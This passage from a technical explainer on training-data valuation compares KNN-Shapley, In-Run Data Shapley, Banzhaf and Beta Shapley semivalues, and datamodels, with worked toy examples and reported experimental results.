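The second line compares two adjacent examples in the ranking. In a random order of arrival, replacing one with the other changes the utility only if fewer than K of the nearer examples have already arrived. This happens with probability min(K, i)/i, and the utility then differs by (r_i − r_(i+1))/K. If both labels are right or both are wrong, the two examples have the same value.

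In an example with K = 1, the three training photographs are the terrier by blue water, a goldfish and a spaniel. The terrier is nearest to the clownfish because of the water, followed by the goldfish and then the spaniel. The spaniel has the wrong label, so its value is 0. The goldfish has the right label, so its value is 0 + 1 · ½ = 0.5. The terrier has the wrong label, so its value is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The same steps give the values for a second test photograph, a terrier on a beach, for which the goldfish is farthest away.

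| Training photograph | Value for the clownfish | Value for the terrier on a beach | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier by blue water | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Goldfish | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Spaniel | 0 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| *Total* | *0* | *1* | *0.5* |

Each total is the performance of the full model, which gets the clownfish wrong and the terrier right, and so gets half of the test photographs right. This method, *KNN-Shapley*, values every training example for one test input at a time and then averages those values over the test inputs, which linearity allows. The first two columns hold the per-prediction scores, and the last column holds the whole-model values.

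Most of the computation is sorting the training examples once for each test input, so the time grows only slightly faster than the size of the training set. Jia and colleagues ran the method on up to ten million examples and found it up to a thousand times faster than sampling. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) later replaced the utility with one that better reflects how nearest-neighbor classifiers perform. This version takes no more time and was better at finding wrong labels on most datasets.

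*Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) notes that other researchers have called KNN-Shapley the most practical technique for large datasets. Many of them use a nearest-neighbor model as a stand-in for a neural network, measuring similarity with the network's internal representation of each example. The values are exact for the stand-in, but nobody can be sure how close they are to the values for the network.

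### Adding up contributions over one training run

In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection to retraining on subsets. Retraining measures an example's average contribution to many models, rather than its contribution to the one a company uses. Their method, *In-Run Data Shapley*, treats each training step as a separate game. The players are the examples in that step's batch, and a group's payoff is how far the validation loss would fall if only that group's gradients updated the model. An example's value is the sum of its Shapley values over all the steps that used it.

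Because each step changes the model only slightly, the values have a simple approximate formula:

value of i = sum over the steps s that used i of [η_s · g_v · g_i − ½ · η_s² · g_i · H_v · G]

At step s, η_s is the learning rate, g_v and g_i are the gradients of the validation loss and of the loss on example i, H_v is the Hessian of the validation loss, and G is the sum of the gradients of all training examples in the batch. The term before the minus sign is the ideal TracIn score, so Wang and colleagues have shown that TracIn is an approximate Shapley value. The term after it accounts for overlap within the batch.

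In the taxi model, suppose the rate is €1 per kilometre, the learning rate is 0.05, and one step adds up the gradients of two copies of the 2 km ride for €3. The rate rises to €1.20, and the loss on the new €3 ride falls by 0.38. Without the correction, each copy gets a value of 0.20, for a total of 0.40. The correction subtracts 0.01 from each, so the total is exactly 0.38. A single copy would get 0.195, so a duplicate in the same step lowers its value only slightly, to 0.19. Copies can also lose value in later steps, because the model learns them sooner and their gradients shrink.

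Every step in this calculation starts from the parameters that the real training run had reached, so In-Run Data Shapley divides up the improvement that actually took place. It doesn't estimate what would have happened if an example had never been in the training set. The owner of the photograph classifier could reasonably share the income from this year's model according to what each photograph contributed to it. The average over many training runs may be more useful for deciding which licences to renew for next year's model. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend scores for the learning algorithm in general when the purpose is to judge data quality.

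The method is fast because it doesn't build a separate gradient for each example. In each layer of a network, an example's gradient is the product of two much shorter lists of numbers, which ordinary training already computes. The method can calculate the product of two gradients directly from those lists, so it only needs to add the validation example to the training batch. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on one graphics processor, they processed 76.2 examples a second with ordinary training, 70.5 with the simpler scores, and 34.4 with the correction for overlap. Calculating the gradients one by one would have reduced the last two figures to 4.2 and 1.8.

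### What In-Run Data Shapley found

The main test of whole-model values used the full validation set of the Pile, a large, already filtered collection of text for training language models. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a random part of the Pile, and about 16% of the training texts had negative values. Some were obviously worthless, such as medical documents that contained only blank spaces, or long lists of meaningless numbers. Others looked normal and may have differed from the validation texts. A new model trained without any of the texts with negative values needed about 25% fewer training steps to reach the same test loss. Removing texts by influence function helped slightly less.

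Two other experiments measured values for one text at a time, so their results are closer to explanations of single predictions. In one, the validation data was a single mathematical text. Research papers soon made up a far larger share of the total value than of the training data. General web pages helped in the first few steps, then briefly had negative values, and ended up near zero. This is probably because they teach basic grammar and common knowledge, which the model needs to learn first.

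In the other, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite a training text more and more freely and used each version in turn as the validation text. They then checked where the original ranked among about 320,000 training texts, averaging the ranks over three originals. The original ranked first for a close paraphrase and about 32nd for a heavy one. For a new text on a loosely related topic, the original still ranked about 142nd, compared with 292nd using influence functions and about 20,900th using keyword search. Wang and colleagues conclude that the owners of training texts deserve payment even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. But a high rank doesn't show how large the contribution was, so the owner of the 142nd text out of 320,000 may be due only a tiny share.

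Keyword search did better at finding training texts from the same field as a whole batch of validation texts. It had the highest score in 11 of the 16 fields. In-Run Data Shapley scored higher than influence functions in nearly all of the fields.

Wang and colleagues also compared methods on 1,000 small photographs, a tenth of which had wrong labels. They measured how often a method ranks a wrongly labelled photograph below a correctly labelled one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. KNN-Shapley scored 0.76, In-Run Data Shapley 0.68 and influence functions 0.65. Data Shapley with retraining scored only 0.58, even with 1,000 training runs. Random differences between those runs probably hid much of the effect of single photographs.

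The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with AdamW. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this mismatch for Adam, a close relative of AdamW. It compares Shapley values estimated by retraining the same model with plain gradient descent and with Adam, and finds a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets. Some of that disagreement could be sampling noise, since such estimates vary a lot anyway.

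Ding and colleagues also leave it unclear how badly the original formula does under Adam, because they give its correlation with the true contributions as 0.11 in one place and 0.74 in another. Their own formula for Adam had a correlation of more than 0.99, and training with it ran at about 95% of normal speed. These "true contributions" are changes within a training run, so the correlations don't show how well either formula predicts the effect of leaving a text out from the start.

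### What people use data valuation for now

*Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) lists current uses of data valuation, including finding mislabelled or harmful examples, setting prices in data markets and investigating a model's failures. It also describes a conflict with privacy. A value is useful because it is sensitive to a single person's record, but that sensitivity can reveal information about the record.

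Pricing and payment mostly involve a few large contributors, which makes Shapley values much easier to compute. *Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning* (2025) gives the example of three hospitals that train a shared model without exchanging patient records. There are only seven possible groups of one or more hospitals, so seven training runs are enough to compute exact values.

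With language models, the aim is more often to decide which texts to train on. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a growing body of work applying Shapley values to *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Even fine-tuning usually takes too much computation to repeat on thousands of subsets. According to *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, researchers either approximate the values with less computation or replace them with scores that need no training. For example, some calculate the values for a simple classifier built on the language model's internal representations, then apply them to the language model itself. Others prompt a language model to judge how valuable each text is. The most valuable texts don't always make the best training set, because each value describes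 a single text rather than how well the chosen texts work together.

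## How do leave-one-out effects, semivalues and datamodels relate to one another?

Leave-one-out effects and Shapley values have each been used to answer both of the owner's questions. Leaving out the terrier changed both the loss on the clownfish and the accuracy on 1,000 photographs, and KNN-Shapley scored the terrier for one test photograph at a time before averaging the scores. Each method can answer both questions because its scores depend on two separate choices. One is what to measure after training, which can be the output for a single input or the performance over a whole validation set. The other is which subsets of the remaining training data to add the example to when calculating its marginal contribution.

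Leave-one-out effects, semivalues and datamodels differ mainly in the subsets they use, and any of them can work with either kind of measurement, of one prediction or of the whole model. People often confuse the choice of subsets with the choice of measurement, as in the definitions of "attribution" and "valuation" in *f-INE*.

### Weights on subset sizes

A *semivalue* is any average of marginal contributions whose weights depend only on subset size. In the form that Tian and colleagues use, it is

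value of i = sum over s from 0 to n−1 of a_s · M_s(i)

Here M_s(i) is the average marginal contribution of example i to all subsets of s other examples. The weights a_s are never negative and add up to 1. Semivalues satisfy all the Shapley axioms except efficiency, so they need not add up to the total improvement.

The leave-one-out effect puts all its weight on the largest subset, and the Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) proposed using the *Banzhaf value*, which Lionel Penrose devised in 1946 to measure voting power and John Banzhaf reinvented in 1964. It gives every subset the same weight, so medium sizes get most of the total weight because they have far more subsets than very small or very large sizes. With 1,000 training examples, more than 99% of the weight falls on subsets of 450 to 550 examples.

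*Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) introduced a family of semivalues with two parameters, α and β. Setting both to 1 gives the Shapley value. Raising α moves weight towards small subsets, while raising β moves it towards large ones, so the result approaches the leave-one-out effect as β grows.

| Semivalue | Weight a_s | Weights for n = 4 (s = 0, 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 if s = n−1, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
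| Shapley | 1/n | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Banzhaf | C(n−1, s) / 2^(n−1) | 1/8, 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 |
| Beta Shapley | C(n−1, s) · B(s+β, n−1−s+α) / B(α, β) | 20/35, 10/35, 4/35, 1/35 (for α = 4, β = 1) |

In the last row, B is the beta function. For whole numbers, B(a, b) = (a−1)!(b−1)!/(a+b−1)!.

### Including each example with probability p

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) offers a simpler way to see how these weights are related. It defines the *average marginal effect* of example i as the expected change in a measured quantity when i is added to a random subset of the other training examples. To form the subset, a probability p is drawn from some chosen distribution, and each of the other examples is included independently with probability p. Lin and colleagues call the measured quantity a "query", which can be a specific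 prediction or the accuracy on a test set.

If p is always 1, every other example is present, and the result is the leave-one-out effect.

If p is always ½, every subset of the other n−1 examples has probability (½)^(n−1). The expected change is therefore the plain average over all these subsets, which is the Banzhaf value.

If p is uniform between 0 and 1, a particular subset of size s comes up with probability

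∫ p^s · (1−p)^(n−1−s) dp = s!(n−1−s)!/n! = 1 / (n · C(n−1, s))

This is the weight of that subset in the Shapley formula. To see the connection with random orders, suppose each example arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. The examples then arrive in random order, and if i arrives at time p, each of the others has already arrived with probability p.

Beta Shapley draws p from a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(β−1) · (1−p)^(α−1), so a large α makes p small. Lin and colleagues write the two parameters in the opposite order, so anyone combining the two methods could easily swap them by mistake.

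In *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, Li and Yu call the result for a fixed p a *weighted Banzhaf value* and reserve the word "semivalue" for scores that come from some distribution of p. This definition of a semivalue rules out a few odd cases, such as counting only subsets of exactly one other example in a training set of three, but it guarantees that adding a completely useless example to the training set leaves the other examples' values unchanged.

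Lin and colleagues vary p, and so the subset size, because nobody knows in advance which sizes will reveal a training example's effect. They planted corrupted images in CIFAR-10, trained networks on random subsets of it, and recorded each network's confidence in the wrong label for one corrupted test image. Randomly removing up to half of the training data did not change this confidence. It changed only when the subsets were between about 10% and 50% of the full size, so the leave-one-out effects were close to zero even though the planted images caused the error.

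### Four copies of one photograph

Suppose the company's training set contains four identical photographs of a clownfish. The classifier labels a certain test photograph correctly if it was trained on at least one of the four, and the other training photographs don't affect that label. The utility is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Adding one copy matters only if the other three are absent, which happens with probability (1−p)³. The scores follow directly:

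- Leave-one-out, with p = 1, gives each copy 0.
- Banzhaf, with p = ½, gives each copy (½)³ = 1/8.
- Shapley, with p uniform, gives each copy ∫ (1−p)³ dp = 1/4.

To predict the effect of removing several copies, the obvious approach is to add up their scores.

| Copies removed | Actual fall in utility | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
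| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The Shapley values correctly predict the fall from removing all four copies, while the Banzhaf values predict half of it and the leave-one-out effects predict none. But the leave-one-out effects are right in every other row, where the Shapley values predict a loss that doesn't happen. The leave-one-out effect is the right measure for an owner who wants to know whether it is safe to delete one copy, but the Shapley values are a better guide to whether the prediction depends on this photograph being in the training data at all.

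The Shapley total is exact here because of efficiency and because no other photograph contributes to this prediction. If the owner removed four photographs from a larger group that all supported the same prediction, their Shapley total could be wrong.

### Random training runs and the choice of weights

With real networks, the choice of weights also affects how much random noise gets into the scores. Kwon and Zou mislabelled a random 10% of 200 training examples and compared the average marginal contributions of the clean and mislabelled ones. The two groups differed clearly when the examples were added to small subsets. On all four datasets they show, the groups overlapped once the subsets had more than 150 examples, where noise can easily hide the small effect of adding one more example. Kwon and Zou therefore recommend giving more weight to small subsets than the Shapley value does.

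Wang and Jia tested how noise from training itself affects data values. They valued 20 CIFAR-10 images, 5 of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for Banzhaf values, but about 0.001 for leave-one-out effects and 0.038 for Shapley values, so the rankings from those two methods were practically unrelated from run to run.

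They also proved that the Banzhaf value, of all semivalues, can withstand the largest total disturbance to the utilities before two clearly different examples swap places in the ranking. The proof considers the worst case, in which all the disturbance could fall on the most heavily weighted subsets. The Banzhaf value protects best against this because it gives every subset the same weight.

Ordinary training noise may follow a different pattern. Li and Yu found that the Banzhaf value was often less stable than a weighted Banzhaf value with p other than ½. In their simplified model of the noise, the best p is above ½ when small training sets give noisier results than large ones, and below ½ when large sets give noisier results. They conclude that no single semivalue is always best.

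Wang and Jia's own results also vary with the task. Data Banzhaf gave the highest accuracy, or tied for it, on 11 of 13 datasets when the values determined how often each example appeared during training. It was best at finding wrong labels on only 6. Data Shapley and one version of Beta Shapley were each best at that on 3, and leave-one-out on 1.

The Banzhaf value has another practical advantage, which is that one set of trained models can be used to score every example. Suppose the company trains 1,000 classifiers, including each photograph in each training set with probability ½. About 500 of them will have seen the terrier. Its estimated value is

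average utility of the models trained with the terrier − average utility of the models trained without it

This is the *difference-of-averages estimator*. The same 1,000 models also give the value of the goldfish and every other photograph, by dividing the models into two groups differently for each photograph. Wang and Jia's bound on the number of models needed for a given accuracy is smaller by a factor of n than their bound for measuring each example's marginal contributions separately.

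Li and Yu showed that this works for any fixed p strictly between 0 and 1. Wang and Jia had believed that it worked only for the Banzhaf value. It fails if p varies from model to model, as it does for the Shapley value, because models that include the terrier then tend to have larger training sets, and the terrier gets credit for the extra data. Lin and colleagues correct for this in a regression by recording an included example as 1/p and an omitted one as −1/(1−p), up to a constant. If only k of the n examples have any effect, their method needs a number of models proportional to k · log(n).

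### How a datamodel is built

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) started from a different problem, how to predict a network's output for one input from only a list of its training examples. A *datamodel* is a simple function that makes this prediction, and theirs was linear. They built it in five steps.

1. Choose a test input and a subset size, such as half of the training set.
2. Draw many random subsets of that size.
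3. Train a new network from scratch on each subset.
4. Record each network's *margin* on the test input, which is its raw score for the right label minus its highest raw score for any other label. A positive margin means that the network gets the input right.
5. Fit a linear function to these results.

The function has the form

predicted margin = θ_0 + sum of θ_i over the examples i in the subset

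and the fit minimises

average of (actual margin − predicted margin)² + λ · sum of |θ_i|

The λ term is a penalty that pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that only a few training examples matter much for any one prediction. Regression with this penalty is called the *lasso*. Ilyas and colleagues chose λ separately for each test input, using networks they had kept out of the fit. The weight θ_i is example i's score for a single prediction, and a positive weight means the example helps.

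Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Each network took about 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor. They could use the same networks to build a datamodel for each of the 10,000 test images, because only the recorded margins and the regression differ from one image to the next.

They then tested the datamodels on new random halves. For each half, they trained 100 networks and averaged their margins. The correlation between the predicted margins and these averages was above 0.99. That is high for such a simple function, but pooling many test images raises the correlation, because some images have much higher margins than others whatever the training subset. Averaging over 100 networks also raises it by removing most of the training noise.

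A much lower figure appears in the paper's appendix, where the rank correlation, averaged over the test images, was 0.32 for datamodels fitted to 100,000 networks. Much of the difference probably comes from random variation between training runs, which no datamodel could predict. So a datamodel can describe quite well how a kind of network behaves on average, but it is a much less accurate guide to what one particular network will do.

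### What the regression weights mean

Suppose the subsets are random halves of the training set, and the regression has no penalty and records each example as +1 if present and −1 if absent. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, as the number of networks grows, the ordinary least-squares weight of each example approaches half the difference between the average output with it and the average output without it, apart from a factor close to 1 for large training sets. The weight is half the difference because going from −1 to +1 is a change of two units. If the regression records 1 and 0 instead, the weight is the full difference.

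An unpenalised datamodel fitted to random halves is therefore very nearly a set of Banzhaf values for one output. The match would be exact if each example were included independently with probability ½, as Wang and Jia point out. In a subset of fixed size, leaving out one example makes room for another, but this hardly matters when there are 50,000 examples.

*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to every inclusion probability p. Without a penalty, each weight equals the average marginal effect at that p. The lasso penalty moves each weight towards zero by λ/(2p(1−p)), and any weight smaller than that in magnitude becomes zero. An example with zero weight in a published datamodel may therefore still have a small effect.

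For the four copies of the clownfish, the best linear fit at p = ½ is

predicted utility = 0.6875 + 0.125 · (number of copies present)

It predicts about 0.69 with no copies, when the true utility is 0, and about 1.19 with all four, when the true utility is 1. These errors have little effect on the fit because only one random subset in sixteen contains no copies.

Shapley values also come from a linear fit, but with different weights on the subsets. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for the features of an input, and it also holds for training examples. A subset of s out of n examples has weight 1/(C(n, s) · s · (n−s)). The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit has to be exact for both. With the four copies, the fit is a straight line from 0 with none present to 1 with all of them, so each copy adds 1/4.

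The subset size in a datamodel has the same role as p. If each subset contains 10% of the training data, each copy gets a weight of about 0.9³ = 0.73. At 50% it gets 0.125, and at 75% only about 0.016. Ilyas and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. Large subsets nearly always contain enough similar photographs that no single one seems to matter. The whole group is sometimes missing from small subsets, so the datamodel divides the effect among its members. Large subsets are better for an unusual photograph that depends on only two or three training images, because with small ones the datamodel may be unable to identify those images.

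Small subsets also require more networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained 1.5 million networks on 10% subsets of CIFAR-10 and 300,000 on 50% subsets, so in both cases each image was in the training data of about 150,000 networks.

The choice of measured output can matter even more than the choice of subsets. Suppose the margin on the test photograph is −1 with no clownfish copies, and each copy adds 2, whichever other copies are present. The label is still right whenever at least one copy is present, but each copy's leave-one-out effect, Banzhaf value and Shapley value are now all 2. The four scores add up to 8, which is how much the margin falls, from 7 to −1, when all four copies are removed. In practice, the fourth copy would probably add less than the first, so measuring the margin would only partly solve the problem.

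Saunshi and colleagues analysed a more general case, in which a prediction is right only if more than half of a group of related examples is present. Measured by correctness, the effect of removing many of them can exceed the sum of their separate effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the number removed. Correctness can't rise above 1, so it doesn't show how much more support a prediction has than it needs, whereas the margin keeps growing with that support.

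The appendix of *Datamodels* shows how much this matters for real networks. With 100,000 networks, the difference of averages had a rank correlation of 0.053 with the actual outputs when Ilyas and colleagues measured correctness. The correlation rose to 0.213 when they measured the margin instead, and to 0.320 when they also replaced the difference of averages with the lasso.

Saunshi and colleagues also estimated that, for almost half of 1,000 test images, the best possible linear datamodel would leave less than 10% of the average squared margin unexplained. This measure can overstate the fit, because a datamodel can reach that level without any information about the training subset if the image's margin hardly varies. The fit was worst for images with margins close to zero, whose predicted labels are most likely to change when the training data changes.

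### Where each method belongs

The table places the methods by both choices.

| Other examples present | One output measured | Overall performance measured |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | Leave-one-out effect on one loss, which influence functions estimate | Leave-one-out value |
| Each with probability ½ | Unpenalised datamodel on random halves | Data Banzhaf |
| Each with another fixed probability | Unpenalised datamodel on larger or smaller subsets | Weighted Banzhaf value |
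| Every subset size equally | KNN-Shapley for one test input | Data Shapley |
| A chosen mix of sizes | Average marginal effect on one prediction | Beta Shapley |

TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley aren't in the table because they divide up the changes within one training run, instead of comparing models trained on different subsets.

Within a row, only the measured quantity changes from left to right. Suppose the four clownfish copies determine the labels of 100 of the 1,000 photographs in a validation set, in the same all-or-nothing way, and affect no others. For accuracy, each copy then has a leave-one-out effect of 0, a Banzhaf value of 0.0125 and a Shapley value of 0.025. These are the scores for the single photograph divided by ten, but they now measure each copy's value to the whole model. Each formula can therefore be used for either attribution or valuation, depending on the measured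 quantity.

The names mostly reflect what researchers happened to be working on, and the methods continue to develop along those lines. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) applies the datamodel approach to single predictions by language models, mainly ones with between 286 million and 1.38 billion parameters. It learns small adjustments to a fixed model's internal activations that imitate the effect of training on each subset, so the model doesn't have to be retrained each time. It then uses the lasso to calculate a score for each training text. In the largest experiment, 1,000 subsets covered about 11.4 million texts. The scores matched the results of retraining more closely than the strongest earlier methods did, and the method was more than 12 times as fast.

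STRIDE assumes that the effect of removing a group of texts is roughly the sum of their separate effects, and its training penalises adjustments that break this rule. It would therefore probably have trouble with four copies of a text when any one of them is enough to produce the effect.

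## Is a whole-model value the average of the effects on single predictions?

When the owner measures the classifier by accuracy or average loss, a training photograph's whole-model value is exactly the average of its values for the individual validation photographs. Under some other common measures, and for some ways of scoring training examples, the two differ.

### Why the averages match

Suppose the validation set has m examples. Let U_j(S) be the performance on example j of a model trained on S, such as 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy is then

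U(S) = (1/m) · sum over j of U_j(S)

1. Adding training example i to a subset S changes U by the average of the changes in the U_j, because the same two models make all m predictions.
2. M_s(i) averages these changes over all subsets of size s. Averaging over subsets and then over validation examples gives the same result as averaging in the other order. So M_s(i) for U is the average of M_s(i) for the separate U_j.
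3. A semivalue multiplies each M_s(i) by a weight a_s and adds up the results. The weights are the same for every j, so

value of i for U = (1/m) · sum over j of (value of i for U_j)

The proof works for any weights a_s, so it covers leave-one-out effects, Shapley values, Banzhaf values and Beta Shapley. It also works if some validation examples count more than others, with a weighted average in place of the plain one. The terrier's leave-one-out effect of +0.002 on accuracy is the plain average of its effects on 1,000 single predictions. It could be (3 − 1)/1,000, for example, if adding the terrier to the training data corrects three predictions and makes one wrong.

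Ghorbani and Zou used this case to justify linearity as a condition of fair valuation. They wrote a model's performance as a sum of losses over test points, and argued that the value of a person's data for predicting two test points should be the sum of its values for predicting each.

For the average of the effects on single predictions to equal the whole-model value, both must use the same semivalue and measure the same quantity. Averaging a training example's scores for the margin on each photograph gives its value for the mean margin. Ranking training examples by this value may produce a different order from ranking them by their value for accuracy.

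### Measures that are not averages

People often use the *F1 score* when one class is rare. For a classifier that looks for fish, it is

F1 = 2 · (fish correctly labelled) / (photographs labelled "fish" + actual fish)

Suppose 10 of 100 validation photographs show fish. The classifier finds 5 of them and also labels 5 dogs "fish", so F1 is 10/20 = 0.50. Correcting the label on one of those dogs raises F1 to 10/19, or about 0.526. If the classifier had found all 10 fish, the same correction would have raised F1 from 20/25 to 20/24, a gain of 0.033 instead of 0.026. Accuracy rises by 0.01 in both cases. The gain in F1 from correcting one label therefore depends on the other 99 labels, so it can't be listed as a separate effect for each photograph.

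Another popular measure, *AUC*, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen fish a higher "fish" score than a randomly chosen dog. This is an average over pairs of photographs. A training example's value for AUC is therefore the average of its values for all the fish–dog pairs, not an average of its effects on single predictions.

| Measure | Average over single validation examples? |
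|---|---|
| Accuracy, average loss | Yes |
| Recall (share of actual fish found) | Yes, over the photographs that show fish |
| Precision (share of "fish" labels that are right), F1 | No, because the denominator changes with the model's predictions |
| AUC | No, but it is an average over pairs |
| Root mean squared error | No, it is the square root of an average |
| Accuracy on the worst-served group | No, it is the lowest of several averages |

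A training example still has a Shapley or Banzhaf value under any of these measures. The owner can calculate it by retraining on subsets and measuring F1 each time, but not by averaging a column of the effect table.

### Scores that do not add up

The identity does not hold for some of the influence estimators that Hammoudeh and Lowd surveyed, even when the measure is a plain average. Influence functions and TracIn, however, are additive because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the separate gradients.

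Additivity doesn't make the averaged estimate accurate, though. In the taxi example, the two influence-function estimates for the 2 km ride for €3 average to zero, while its true leave-one-out effects average to +0.056, a small benefit.

Datamodels fitted with the lasso aren't additive. Suppose a training photograph raises the margin of one validation photograph by 3 and lowers the margin of another by 1, and the penalty moves every weight 1 closer to zero. The separate datamodels give the training photograph weights of 2 and 0, which average 1. The training photograph also raises the mean margin by 1, but the penalty reduces its weight to 0 in a datamodel fitted to that mean.

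Some rules for dividing credit also aren't linear. The *least core* looks for values that add up to the full improvement and give no group of examples much less than it could achieve alone. When several sets of values do this equally well, the *egalitarian least core* picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that this rule is efficient and treats equal contributors equally, but isn't linear.

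In a small example, one validation photograph gets the right label only if training photographs 1 and 2 are both present. Another gets it whenever photograph 1 is present, and photograph 3 makes no difference to either. For the separate labels, the egalitarian least core gives values of (½, ½, 0) and (1, 0, 0), which add up to (1½, ½, 0). For the total number of right labels, it gives (1, 1, 0), because a value of 1 for photograph 1 matches the one right label it achieves alone, and the rule selects the more equal split. Shapley values would come to (1½, ½, 0) either way.

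### Two worlds with the same averages

Even when the identity holds, averaging loses information. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three clients who supply training data. The validation set contains equal numbers of examples from three sources, A, B and C. The model gets all of a source's examples right if at least one client supplied data from that source, and none of them otherwise.

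In one world, each client holds data from a different source. The table shows each client's Shapley value for accuracy on each source.

| Source | Client 1 (holds A) | Client 2 (holds B) | Client 3 (holds C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Mean* | *1/3* | *1/3* | *1/3* |

In the other world, clients 1 and 2 both hold data from A and B. Whichever is added first in a random order gets all the credit for those sources, so each client's value is ½ for A and ½ for B.

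| Source | Client 1 (holds A and B) | Client 2 (holds A and B) | Client 3 (holds C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Mean* | *1/3* | *1/3* | *1/3* |

A buyer who can afford only two clients needs to know which world this is. In the world with three separate sources, any pair gives an accuracy of 2/3. In the other world, clients 1 and 2 together also give 2/3, but client 3 with either of them gets everything right. The buyer can't tell the two worlds apart from the averages, but the full table shows that clients 1 and 2 have identical columns, a sign that they help with the same sources.

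Banzhaf values are also 1/3 for every client in both worlds, but leave-one-out effects differ. They are 1/3 for each client when the sources are separate, and 0, 0 and 1/3 when clients 1 and 2 hold the same data. Leave-one-out effects would still fail to distinguish other pairs of worlds, since Wang and colleagues extend the theorem behind their example to several semivalues, including leave-one-out.

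The effect table also loses some information. Suppose clients 1 and 2 each hold half of what the model needs for A and B, so it can learn those sources only with data from both. Whichever of the two is added second now gets the credit, and the table is the same as when they held identical data. But a model trained on data from clients 1 and 3 now has an accuracy of 1/3 instead of 1. Each entry is an average over subsets, so it can be the same whether two clients can replace each other or are both needed.

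### The cost of the table and the cost of its average

For methods that retrain on subsets, the full table of effects on single predictions takes hardly any more computation than the averages. Measuring accuracy already requires running each model on every validation example, so the researcher only needs to save the separate results, as Ilyas and colleagues did for their datamodels. Tian and colleagues split validation accuracy into Shapley values for each validation example with little extra computation. They combine these values non-linearly, because a plain average would just give the ordinary Data Shapley values.

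The table is noisier than its averages, however, because random changes in separate predictions partly cancel out when a column is averaged. Enough training runs for a stable average may be too few for reliable single entries. Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley also stops adding examples once overall performance is close to its final level. Some predictions may still become right after that point while others become wrong, and the table would miss those changes. The table also takes more storage, with 500 million entries for CIFAR-10 compared with 50,000 averages.

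With gradient methods, by contrast, the average loss over the validation set has a single gradient, so an influence function needs only one difficult calculation to value the training data for the whole set. Finding the effects on each prediction separately takes one such calculation per validation example.

| Method | Cost of the averages | Cost of the table for m validation examples |
|---|---|---|
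| Retraining on subsets | All the training runs | The same training runs |
| KNN-Shapley | m sorts | The same m sorts |
| Influence function | 1 inverse-Hessian calculation | m inverse-Hessian calculations |
| MAGIC | 1 pass back through training | m passes back through training |

The difference is greatest for MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, because each pass takes about as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) calls such a pass a replay. One replay can measure any weighted sum of the table's rows, including their average. Chen and colleagues asked how well they could reconstruct the table from fewer replays than it has rows.

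They measure a few well-chosen sums of rows and then approximate every row as a mixture of those sums. An extra forward pass for each replay gives the numbers needed to find the best mixture. They developed two ways to choose the sums. MAGE chooses them to minimise the total squared error of the table, so rows with large effects matter most. SPELL rescales the rows so that every prediction counts equally.

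They tested both on 500 predictions by an image network trained on CIFAR-10, and on 500 by a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from short stories. To check the scores, they removed random 1% subsets of the training data and retrained 300 times. The table shows the average rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes.

| Method | Replays | Image network | Language model |
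|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC (exact table) | 500 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

With 100 replays, MAGE reconstructed the image network's table with a relative error of 0.16, compared with 0.78 for SPELL, but SPELL predicted the effects of removal better. The rows with the largest effects dominate the overall error, so many rows with smaller effects can be badly wrong without raising it much.

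Using a fifth of the full compute therefore gives scores for single predictions that are about half as accurate as the exact ones. An owner who only wants the averages can calculate them exactly with one replay, as long as the measure is average loss. Accuracy won't work as the measure, because it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

### How much each validation example counts

An average also depends on which validation examples the owner includes and how much weight each one gets. In the table of invented effects, the terrier by blue water hurt the clownfish prediction but helped both dog predictions. The next table shows how the averages change when the owner changes the clownfish's weight and divides the rest equally between the dogs.

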